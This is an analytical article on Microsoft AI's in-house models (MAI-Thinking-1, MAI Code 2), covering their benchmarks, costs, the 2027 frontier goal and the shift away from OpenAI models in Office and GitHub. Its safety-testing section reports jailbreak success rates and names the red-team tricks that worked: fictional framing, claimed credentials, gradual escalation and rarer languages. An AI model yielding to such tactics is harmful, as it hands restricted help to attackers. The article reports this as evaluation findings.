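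Independence from OpenAI is a stronger reason for Microsoft not to train its models on OpenAI's answers. If it needed OpenAI's latest model to train its own, it would still have to wait for OpenAI. Such training might also make a model subject to the contract's compute thresholds. By avoiding it, Microsoft keeps a better claim to build its next model as large as it likes.

#### What the refusal covers

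At the Build conference, Suleyman's division promised "zero distillation", according to the transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). This means Microsoft did not train the model to copy other companies' models. It did train the merged model to copy its own specialist models, which is technically also distillation. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* confirms that the later stages of training used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

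Other companies' models also had some influence. The team used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find near-duplicates in its data and a larger one to rate web pages about code. These models helped select MAI-Base-1's training data but generated none of it. AI models also assigned many of the rewards in reinforcement learning, and Microsoft has not named most of these models. If some came from OpenAI, the new model may have learned a little of their preferences. The model also divides text into tokens using OpenAI's published vocabulary. The team had made vocabularies that worked somewhat better, but it kept OpenAI's because that one was compatible with its existing tools.

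Microsoft's description of its training data is more doubtful. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) called the datasets "clean and appropriately licensed", but the technical report describes a mixture of licensed text and text that is merely public, including web pages, code from GitHub and Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Microsoft's crawler avoids websites whose owners ask it to stay away, but owners who haven't objected haven't necessarily granted a license. Customers can't check the claim because Microsoft keeps the full list of its sources secret.

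Refusing to train on answers from another company's model must have slowed Microsoft down, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Microsoft had to collect millions of problems, build software to grade answers to them, and recover from repeated collapses in training. Much of that work will also be useful for the next model, whereas another model's answers would soon be out of date.

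### The launch results

At launch, Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1 mainly with two of Anthropic's models, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Claude Opus 4.6:

| Test | What it measures | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Difficult repairs to real software | 52.8% | Not given | 53.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Easier repairs, all in the language Python | 73.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
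| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Varied tasks through typed commands | 46.0% | 59.1% | 65.4% |
| AIME 2025 | A mathematics competition for schools | 97.0% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 84.2% | 89.9% | 91.3% |

The result on SWE-Bench Pro attracted the most attention because it put the model level with Opus. The test has 731 tasks, so the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points in each direction, and the 0.6-point gap between the two models is too small to show which is better. The comparison is also uncertain because Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers' announcements, and those developers may have used different tools and settings.

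MAI-Thinking-1 did much worse on Terminal-Bench. The team says this is because the model never practised on tasks of that type, while SWE-Bench Pro closely resembles its training, with a real repository, a described fault and hidden tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model also had the same two tools it had trained with. Microsoft said at Build that it had not specifically targeted any of these benchmarks, which can be true even if the model is best at the kind of work it practised. MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model that Microsoft launched on the same day, uses only 5 billion parameters per token and scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro, so a good result there evidently doesn't require a large general model.

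The mathematics score is convincing, although the 2025 competition took place before the team finished collecting web pages, so some answers could have slipped past its filters. The model scored 94.5% on the 2026 competition, which took place after the collection ended, and the two scores differ by less than one problem out of 30.

Customers may not get quite the same results. For the mathematics and science tests, Microsoft let the model write up to 256,000 tokens per answer. With a limit of 128,000, its score on AIME 2025 fell to 95.0%. The public preview, which opened in August, has a limit of 64,000 tokens, according to the model's entry in Azure's catalogue, *MAI-Thinking-1*.

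#### The comparison by human raters

Microsoft also paid Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, to compare answers without knowing which model had produced them. The 1,276 English tasks came from experts and from conversations with Microsoft's consumer Copilot, and 30% had more than one turn. For each task, a rater checked both answers for mistakes and other faults, then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale.

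| MAI-Thinking-1 against | Won | Tied | Lost | Average preference, from −1.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | +0.07 (± 0.06) |
| Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 (± 0.06) |

Microsoft's model did beat Sonnet, but only by about 50 tasks out of 1,276. It won because its answers were shorter and had a better tone. The two models were about equal on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. The tasks came from Copilot, which gave Microsoft's model some advantage because Microsoft had trained it with Copilot conversations and a detailed style guide. The tasks also left out coding environments and outside tools, where Sonnet did better in the other tests.

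Microsoft AI announced MAI-Thinking-1's win over Sonnet in its launch post but left out the loss to Opus, which appears only in the technical report. In the post, the company also described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Opus on SWE-Bench Pro. Someone who read only the post would probably think the model was closer to Opus than it was.

### Safety tests and their limits

Microsoft tested whether MAI-Thinking-1 refused dangerous requests and whether it answered harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The team looked at both results together because a model could do well on the first test by refusing everything, or on the second by answering everything. In five of eight subject areas, including self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, MAI-Thinking-1 balanced the two better than Sonnet 4.6.

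The team then tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules:

| Type of attack | How often it worked on MAI-Thinking-1 | On Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One simple trick, such as a standard wrapper around the request | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Several tricks together, or other languages | 17.6% | 17.4% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 26.8% | 25.1% |

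These rates are similar to those of the best-known models, but a persistent attacker still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The results for Opus include any filters Anthropic runs around its model.

People also attacked the model by hand, spending five to ten turns in each of more than 2,170 planned scenarios trying to talk it into breaking a rule. They often succeeded by presenting a request as fiction, claiming professional credentials or asking the model to expand a cautious answer little by little. Outside testers found that the model refused some requests in English but answered them in Yoruba, Khmer and other less common languages. After further training on such cases, attacks in the main problem areas succeeded about 22% less often, and the gap between languages narrowed but did not close.

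Nearly all of this concerns what the model will write when asked for something harmful. The manual tests by Microsoft AI's own team were mostly in English and did not cover tool use, a large omission for a model trained to edit files and run commands. Microsoft warns in the catalogue entry that it has not evaluated the model as a fully autonomous agent that acts on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls.

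Microsoft also left structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of scope for this release. These tests measure how much a model could help someone who had bypassed its refusals, for example to make a weapon. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It provides for both monitoring early signs of these capabilities and deeper assessment, so Microsoft may have decided that a medium-sized model did not need the full tests. It would be much harder to justify skipping the full tests for a frontier model in 2027.

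## The 2027 target and how close Microsoft is to it

Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a medium-sized model, and Mustafa Suleyman aims to build a much stronger one. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he told Bloomberg in an interview published on 2 April 2026, two months before MAI-Thinking-1 came out. "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art." He was talking about models that respond to or generate text, images and audio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

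The 2027 target is an objective rather than a guarantee, and its date is imprecise. "By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which was less than a month away in early December 2026, or any time before the year ends. *Microsoft Plans to Build Advanced AI Models by 2027* (Curry, 2026) described a plan of 12 to 18 months, which would end between April and October 2027.

### Suleyman's other dates

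Suleyman has given several other timescales, and they don't all refer to the same thing:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | "A good year or two" to produce frontier models | November 2026 to November 2027 |
| November 2025 | Several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to self-sufficiency | 2028 or later |
| March 2026 | World-class models "over the next 5 years" | Up to 2031 |
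| April 2026 | State of the art "by 2027" | Some time between January and December 2027 |

The two estimates for a frontier model are consistent. Self-sufficiency would take longer because Microsoft would also have to run the model for everyone who uses its products and keep producing new versions as good as OpenAI's.

In June, Suleyman told the news site Semafor that after only six months of work, Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the state of the art from "just a few months ago". This was true on one coding test, where Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. On Terminal-Bench, it was 19 points behind. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, so a gap of a few months can be large.

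### What would count as state of the art

One reasonable measure is the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from nine sets of tasks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October, 60% of the score came from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on.

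These were the leading scores in mid-November:

| Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the score for Fable, and *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (2026), by the engineer Aleinikov, gives the score for Neon. The other scores follow from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

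Google's best model was four points behind Anthropic's, and few people would deny that Google is at the frontier. Microsoft could therefore fairly claim to have met the text part of its target if it released a general model within four or five points of the leader. The comparison has to be with the leader at the time of release, because the highest score can change quickly. It rose from 58 on 27 October to 65 about three weeks later.

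The choice of test also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. With so many tests available, a company can usually find one its model wins, so Microsoft would need good results on several broad ones.

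### Compute for a frontier model

In April, Curry reported that Microsoft would increase its computing power for leading-edge models over the next 12 months, but gave no amount. Microsoft had trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 on about one-fortieth as many chips as Anthropic rents from SpaceX. This comparison exaggerates the difference in computing power, since Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers, and Microsoft has far more chips than it used for one training run.

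Reuters' figure of around 10 trillion parameters for the largest models in development is about ten times the size of MAI-Thinking-1, but it is a weak measure of how far behind Microsoft is. Microsoft's small coding model nearly matched MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the cost of training depends on how many parameters work on each token. Suppose Microsoft trained a model with 10 trillion parameters on the same 33.55 trillion tokens, and its 8,192 chips worked at the same speed as before:

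| Design | Parameters used on each token | Training compute | Time without interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, using the same fraction as MAI-Thinking-1 | 361 billion | 7 × 10²⁵ operations | About 7 months |
| Every parameter works on every token | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²⁷ operations | About 16 years |

The seven-month version gives a rough idea of what Microsoft would need. If faults again took up a tenth of the time, a run that started on 1 January 2027 would end in mid-August. Reinforcement learning would follow, so the model might only just be ready by the end of the year. With twice as many chips, the run would end in late April. Microsoft may already have started such a run without announcing it.

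Money is unlikely to stop Microsoft. Suleyman told Semafor that the company had the resources "to make sure that we do catch up". Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX comes to about $3,800 per chip each month. At that rate, the seven-month run would cost roughly $240 million, less than 1% of Microsoft's profit in the September 2026 quarter. The estimate is rough because the chips are different models, and the experiments before a final run can cost at least as much as the run itself. Even so, the harder choice for Microsoft is whether to use chips that Azure customers are waiting for.

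#### Maia chips

Microsoft also designs its own chips. Aleinikov describes the current one, Maia 200, as an inference chip, meaning that it runs finished models. He reports a 1.7-fold gain in tokens per watt. In a data centre short of electricity, such a gain would let Microsoft serve the same users with about 59% of the power and use the rest for Nvidia chips that train models.

Maia chips might also help with training more directly, because generating a model's answers during reinforcement learning is inference too. However, using two kinds of chip could worsen the small arithmetic differences that had already made some of Microsoft's training runs collapse.

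The main benefit of Maia is probably lower running costs. Suleyman told Semafor that designing models and chips for each other could make Microsoft the lowest-cost company at the frontier. Lower costs would make a frontier model more profitable, but Microsoft has to train the model first.

### The models of November 2026

On 17 November Microsoft released seven models at its Ignite conference. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) makes these comparisons for the cybersecurity and coding models:

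| Model | Intended use | Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Defending large collections of code | Better than GPT-6 Astra on one security test, at under 2% of the cost per task |
| MAI Code 2 | Difficult programming | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Routine programming | As good as GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20% |

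None of them replaced MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI's website still listed as the company's reasoning model after the launch. Microsoft's best general model was therefore six months old by early December, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models in that time.

The division may be further ahead than this suggests, because it could have built MAI Code 2 on a newer base model. GitHub (2026) calls MAI Code 2 a "general purpose coding model" and recommends it for deep debugging and for changes across many files. But programming is only part of a frontier model's work. According to TrustList's *MAI Code 2*, Microsoft says it has not yet tuned its new coding models for fundamental science or very long agent tasks. Science alone makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index.

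Microsoft is much closer to its target in image generation. In June, Suleyman announced that MAI-Image-2.5 had overtaken Google's Nano Banana Pro on Arena, a website where people vote on the outputs of competing models. The next version came second there, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, according to a headline on Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash*. Microsoft AI advertises MAI Image 2.7, from November, as number one. Arena's rankings are better evidence than Microsoft's own tests because they come from public votes.

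The evidence for audio is more mixed. In April, Microsoft said its new transcription model was more accurate than its competitors in 11 of 25 cases. By June, Suleyman was calling a later version the best transcription model in the world. Microsoft's website now also lists models that generate speech and hold spoken conversations, but I know of no independent ranking that covers all three kinds of model.

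### How good MAI Code 2 is

There was still no independent score for MAI Code 2 in the days after its release. Aleinikov noted that Artificial Analysis had not listed it, and TrustList found no outside test. In its October announcement, Artificial Analysis discussed a dozen models from seven companies, none of them Microsoft's. For now, the best evidence is Microsoft's own, which Aleinikov breaks down by test:

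| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 |

The claim that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of Opus 5.5's performance is based on the ratio of their average scores. The gap is much larger on SWE-Atlas, which Aleinikov describes as a test of complex work across a whole repository. A customer who mostly does that kind of work would get about 75% of Opus's performance.

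These results can't be compared directly with the independent ones because Artificial Analysis uses newer versions of two of the tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the new FrontierCode, ten points lower than its score on the old version in Microsoft's comparison.

Microsoft's test setup also favored its own model. All the models worked through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, and Suleyman had told Semafor in June that Microsoft wanted its models to be the best in the world at using GitHub. For that purpose, it collects records of how people use its tools. Opus 5.5 might do better in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

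Microsoft did not compare MAI Code 2 with the strongest models of November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol was out of date by launch day, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores two points higher on the Intelligence Index at the same price per token.

In blind comparisons, 258 raters preferred user interfaces designed by MAI Code 2 to those designed by GPT-6.1 Sol 64% of the time, according to TrustList and Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Flash*.

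### What a completed task costs

A cheap model that fails more often is not necessarily cheaper to use. The consultancy DoiT estimates the cost of a completed task as:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

*微软编程 AI 模型* (吴, 2026) reports that in Microsoft's tests, an attempt cost an average of $0.309 with MAI Code 2, $0.761 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 with Opus 5.5. At the models' average success rates, that works out to $0.49, $1.19 and $9.66 per completed task. MAI Code 2 costs about 5% as much as Opus 5.5 by either measure.

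DoiT's formula assumes that someone can keep running a model until it succeeds. In practice, a model that fails once is likely to fail again on the same problem, and a developer has to step in. The average cost is then:

cost per task = cost per attempt + (failure rate × cost of repairing a failure)

Suppose that each repair takes an hour and costs $100, which is an invented figure:

| | MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
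|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $0.31 | $0.76 | $6.31 |
| Failure rate | 36.8% | 35.9% | 34.7% |
| Average cost of repairs per task | $36.80 | $35.90 | $34.70 |
| Total per task | $37.11 | $36.66 | $41.01 |

MAI Code 2 is now only about 10% cheaper than Opus, and slightly more expensive than Sol. Developers' time makes up almost all of the cost, so small differences in success rates matter more than large differences in price. MAI Code 2 stays cheaper than Opus until a repair costs about $286, or nearly three hours of work at this rate.

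On tasks like those in SWE-Atlas, however, Opus would be cheaper, with a total of $48.81 compared with $57.21 for MAI Code 2, if an attempt costs the same as in the other tests. Opus is cheaper whenever a repair takes more than 25 minutes.

Three details of the pricing also make MAI Code 2 look cheaper than it may turn out to be:

- The figures use a half-price offer that ends on 17 May 2027, according to Aleinikov. At the full price, an attempt would cost $0.62, or 81% of what GPT-6.1 Sol costs instead of about 40%.
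- During the offer, each token costs a quarter as much as one from Sol, but each task costs 41% as much. MAI Code 2 therefore seems to use about 1.6 times as many tokens per task, unless discounts for repeated input explain the difference.
- Microsoft ran the models at their highest reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 cost ten times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest. A customer could turn it down for easy tasks, though its score on the index fell from 58 to 35.

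A company could also try MAI Code 2 first, run automatic tests on the result, and send only the failures to Opus. If Opus solved 30% of those failures (another invented figure), the average cost would fall to about $28 per task, including repairs. Starting with GPT-6.1 Sol instead would cost about the same. This approach works only if the tests reliably catch bad code, since an unnoticed error can cost far more than $100.

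### Why Microsoft emphasises price

Microsoft's November announcements were mostly about price. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) places MAI Code 2 at "the frontier of price-performance" for common business programming, whereas Suleyman had spoken in April of the absolute frontier. Smith (2026) suggests in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* that Microsoft is betting software teams need cheap, specialised models more than the strongest model for every job.

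One can see this as a retreat. Microsoft set a target it may miss, then released models it could judge by an easier standard. It compared MAI Code 2 with models below the top of the index and did not release a successor to its general model. If Microsoft had expected to lead within months, it might have been more eager to show progress.

Ali Farhadi, who runs the Superintelligence team, sees specialised models as a different way to compete. He told GeekWire in August that AI was moving from an era of "frontier labs" to one of "frontier ecosystems". In the new era, a company would win by connecting models to its customers' data and software and letting each customer adapt them. His team was working with the Mayo Clinic, for example, on a medical model based on the clinic's records. Farhadi said that getting the same quality for a fraction of the cost was "just a no-brainer". He said "I don't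 understand what that means" when asked about AGI, the goal that OpenAI and Anthropic have set themselves.

Some of Microsoft's customers support Farhadi's argument. A developer of automated driving software trained MAI Code 2 Flash on its past code fixes, then tested it on cases where people had to rework the fixes from the developer's usual frontier models. The adapted model's fixes were ready to use in 44% of those cases, at less than a tenth of the cost. This is impressive, but Microsoft chose which customers to quote. The developer also tested only cases where the frontier models had fallen short, so the result doesn't show how often Microsoft's model would fail at tasks they did well.

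Kan and colleagues also write that Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 per index task according to Artificial Analysis, is already not worth its cost for many tasks. This supports Microsoft's view of the market for routine work. But they recommend judging frontier models in the fields where the strongest ones are most valuable, and Microsoft would have little to sell in those fields without a frontier model of its own.

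The two explanations are compatible. Cheap models bring in revenue and usage data while Microsoft prepares a larger one, and it moved the AI Frontiers researchers into a division devoted to scaling up, which suggests that it still wants to build larger models. I think competing on cost is a sensible business plan and probably the quickest way to reduce what Microsoft spends on other companies' models. But it would not fulfil what Suleyman promised in April, even if MAI Code 2 is as good as Microsoft says.

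Microsoft also can't rely on low prices for long unless its models keep improving. In late October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the Intelligence Index. Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol reached the same score for about 15% of the cost per task. The leading laboratories can use what they learn from their largest models to improve their cheaper ones, so Microsoft may need a frontier model to compete even on price.

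## Replacing OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products

Microsoft can reduce its use of OpenAI's models without having a frontier model of its own. Small models can handle many requests in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft's own small models are cheap to run. Microsoft can also choose a model separately for each request, so it can move work off OpenAI's models gradually and check the results as it goes.

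### How a product changes models

A request to Copilot goes through a harness, the software around the model. Suppose someone asks Copilot in Outlook to find a time for a meeting:

1. The harness collects the relevant emails and calendar entries and adds instructions for the model.
2. A router picks a model by the expected quality, speed and cost for that kind of task.
3. The model answers, or asks for a tool such as a calendar search. The harness runs the tool and returns the result.
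4. Microsoft records what the user did next, for example whether they kept the answer or asked again.

On Microsoft's earnings call in July 2026, Satya Nadella said that the company keeps memory and context in the harness, outside the model, so that any model is "swappable". Users can choose a model or leave the choice to the router. Nadella said in October that 90% of Copilot queries used the automatic mode (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). That figure includes requests that the router sent to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it does not show the share that went to Microsoft's own.

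In June, Microsoft AI started by offering its small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, to about 10% of individual users. It later reported that developers accepted the model's code about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Such a test needs more suggestions when the difference between the models is smaller. Suppose developers accept 30% of the old model's suggestions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 33% at the usual 5% significance level, Microsoft would need only about 3,800 suggestions from each model. Detecting a rise to 30.3% would take about 370,000 from each.

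The comparison is fair only if the models got similar requests. Microsoft AI has not said whether it assigned requests at random. If the router sent easier requests to MAI-Code-1-Flash, developers would have accepted more of its code even if the model was no better.

#### Moving requests and moving spending

MDASH, Microsoft's security system, shows how far a small model can go. Its designers gave up to 90% of tasks to an in-house model and kept GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10%, according to Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*. Suppose that GPT-5.4 costs 20 times as much per task, which is an invented figure:

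| 100 tasks | In-house model | GPT-5.4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 does everything | 0 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.4 does the hardest 10 | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 290 |

Microsoft saves about 85%, but OpenAI's model still accounts for 69% of the remaining cost. Microsoft could not simply remove that model, because it does the work the smaller one can't.

### What makes switching hard

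Engineers write a product's instructions for a particular model. They add a sentence because the model keeps breaking a rule, or describe a tool in whatever wording produces the fewest mistakes. Another model may follow the rule without that sentence, or may apply the sentence wrongly. Mustafa Suleyman told Semafor that it was "very important that the model is tuned to the harness". Such tuning helps Microsoft's own models work in its products, but each new outside model still needs testing and adjustment.

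Customers also ask for models by name. Developers can select one from a menu in GitHub Copilot, and many already know which they prefer. In November, GitHub added Microsoft's MAI Code 2 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Company administrators can block Microsoft's models, although GitHub turns new models on by default. Microsoft can therefore promote its own coding models, but it would probably lose customers if it removed the others.

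Microsoft has more freedom with a button that summarises an email, because few users know or care which model is behind it.

### What Microsoft has moved

On 7 July 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the work, that Microsoft had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some features of Excel and Outlook. Microsoft's models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week, a small part of the company's overall AI usage, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026). The person told Bloomberg that Microsoft was increasingly worried about the cost of the best outside models, according to Wheatley's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (2026).

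Wheatley notes that Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week, so tens of thousands would be around 1% at most. Microsoft had over 30 million paid seats for its office Copilot at the end of June, so even 100,000 prompts a week would be only one for every 300 seats. That is about right for a careful test, but far too little to affect Microsoft's costs.

Microsoft had already started using its own models in some products. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* reported in June that Excel was sending some Copilot prompts to an in-house model. In April, Microsoft had told investors that its image model was in use in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it wanted to use its own models to reduce the cost of providing its products.

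Microsoft declined to comment on Bloomberg's story and did not publish a list of the features it had moved, according to Office Watch. But it confirmed the Excel change two weeks later. Nadella then said early results were promising in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook, and that Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next, according to the French article *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*.

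By the end of July, Suleyman could give a longer list:

| Product | What the in-house model does | Result that Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Everyday programming | Millions of developers had used it since June |
| Excel | The most common Copilot tasks | Quality comparable to GPT-5.6 on those tasks |
| PowerPoint | Generates images | Up to 84% lower chip costs than with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 |
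| Bing Image Creator | Generates images by default | None given |
| OneDrive | Handles the main image edits by default | Users saved the results 26% more often |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | Speaks to callers | Up to 89% lower chip costs |
| Dragon Copilot, for doctors | Transcribes speech in 58 languages | Half the previous rate of transcription and language-identification errors |

Most of the clearest replacements involve images and speech. Separate models handle these jobs, so Microsoft can replace them without changing the main text model, which reads documents and plans the work. The main text model is harder to replace because it may have to handle a simple summary, a legal question and a request to rewrite a spreadsheet in one Copilot conversation.

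#### How much money it saves

Suleyman wrote that the new models saved 50% to 90% of chip costs "in many cases". He did not say how many cases, and the two most precise figures are both maximums ("up to"). Microsoft has not published a total saving. If it moved 1% of its requests to the new models and cut the cost of those requests by 90%, its total bill would fall by only 0.9%.

The saving also depends on whose model Microsoft replaces. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 and runs them on its own machines, including its Maia chips. Using them less mostly frees computing capacity, which Microsoft can rent to Azure customers waiting for it. Anthropic charges Microsoft for using its Claude models, so replacing one of them may save more cash than replacing an OpenAI model that needs the same number of chips.

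#### Expansion after July

Microsoft has since expanded most visibly in programming. MAI Code 1.1 Flash replaced the June model at a quarter of the price. Microsoft AI reported that developers kept 4% more of the new model's code and returned 9% more often. In October the company also released a compressed version that runs on a developer's computer, so Microsoft doesn't pay for the computing. But the company recommends a machine with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have.

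GitHub Copilot got MAI Code 2 in November. *코파일럿 MAI Code 2* (송, 2026) points out that the model's advertised savings are based on a discounted price. GitHub offers the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash even to free users. Microsoft has an especially good reason to give these users a cheap model, since they bring in no subscription revenue.

### Frontier Tuning

Microsoft also sells the method behind its Excel model to other companies, under the name Frontier Tuning. A customer starts with one of Microsoft's models and trains a private copy of it on the customer's own work:

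1. The customer collects records of how its employees do a task, including the documents they used and the decisions they made.
2. Engineers build a practice environment, with copies of the software and a way to score the result.
3. The model practises the task there through reinforcement learning.
4. The customer tests the model on cases that it has not seen before.

The dairy company Land O'Lakes tuned MAI-Thinking-1 to help formulate butter. According to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), the company used thousands of internal documents, as well as Teams messages and emails that employees had written during the work. A Microsoft product manager said the tuned model was more accurate than GPT-5.5 and ten times as cost-efficient.

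Suleyman promised in June that customers' institutional knowledge would stay theirs and that they would control the tuned model. A customer that moved to another supplier could still use its records, but would have to train the new supplier's model on them from the beginning. Frontier Tuning may therefore make customers less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on Microsoft.

#### Did the Excel model match GPT-5.4 at a tenth of the cost?

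Microsoft's best-known example is one of its own models, tuned for Excel. At the Build conference in June, Suleyman's division said the model was comparable to GPT-5.4 and "up to 10X more efficient". These two claims rest on very different evidence.

Microsoft based its claim about quality on "public and private benchmarks" that it did not name. In July, Microsoft AI reported that feedback from Excel users put the model on par with the newer GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks", but it did not publish the ratings or define those tasks. A small model is most likely to keep up on common requests such as sorting a table or writing a formula, so users could rate the two models equally even if GPT-5.6 was much better at building a complicated financial forecast. Still, Microsoft probably would not have released the model to paying customers if its quality had been obviously worse.

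The second part, on efficiency, was a projection. Microsoft AI said in a footnote to the transcript of the Build talk that it had compared output tokens per dollar. It used OpenAI's public prices and estimated the price of its own model by adjusting the prices of MAI models of other sizes.

This is a poor measure of what Microsoft saves in Excel. The cost of a task is:

cost per task = tokens per task × cost per token

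Tokens per dollar doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs to complete a task. The Excel model's tenfold advantage would fall to fivefold if it needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4, and rise to twentyfold if it needed half as many. OpenAI's public price also includes OpenAI's profit, but Microsoft runs GPT-5.4 itself. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-5.4 sold for $10 per million tokens and cost $4 to run, and the Excel model cost $1 to run, the Excel model would be ten times as efficient by the public price but only four times as efficient by what Microsoft spends.

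In July, Microsoft gave percentages for its savings in PowerPoint and its call-centre software, but for Excel it claimed only "significantly lower cost". The Excel saving is probably still large, because Microsoft trained the July version from MAI-Code-1-Flash, which uses only 5 billion parameters per token, and can run it on older Nvidia chips that are much less scarce than the newest ones. The claim about quality is plausible for routine work. The tenfold cost reduction is an estimate that Microsoft has not confirmed with a measured cost.

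#### Customers' results

Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* has more recent examples from customers:

| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Standard analysis of its 5G network | Better than GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fiftieth of the cost |
| Alaska Airlines | Classifying reports about aircraft | 91% accuracy, higher than GPT-6.1 Sol's |
| Optimizely | Writing code for A/B tests of websites | Score up from 66.1 to 83.6 after tuning, at about a fifteenth of GPT-6.1 Sol's cost per success |

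These are narrow, repetitive jobs, which suit tuning well. But each customer compared a model tuned on its own records with a general model that wasn't. Another company's small model might have done just as well after the same training. Optimizely's rise from 66.1 to 83.6 is the fairest evidence, because it compares Microsoft's model before and after tuning. Microsoft also chose the examples and doesn't report how many customers tried Frontier Tuning without success.

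### Anthropic's models and the Claude Code decision

Microsoft was bringing other companies' models into its products before it had good ones of its own. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic is reportedly joining the mix*, Microsoft arranged in 2025 to use Anthropic's Claude in its office software and to pay Amazon's cloud business, where Claude ran, for access. Microsoft already had OpenAI's models but was willing to pay a competitor of Azure for Claude, so it evidently thought Claude was better for some tasks.

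In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) told administrators that Claude would become an option for editing Word documents by late May. Microsoft turned the option on by default in most of the world but left it off in the European Union, the UK and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Companies there got a second supplier of models in Word only if an administrator turned the option on.

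Microsoft's employees had also started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By early June, Microsoft had told staff in some divisions that it would end their access and to use GitHub Copilot instead, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. These people attributed the decision to the high cost of tokens and Microsoft's wish to improve its own product. Some employees objected because they saw the decision as cost-cutting.

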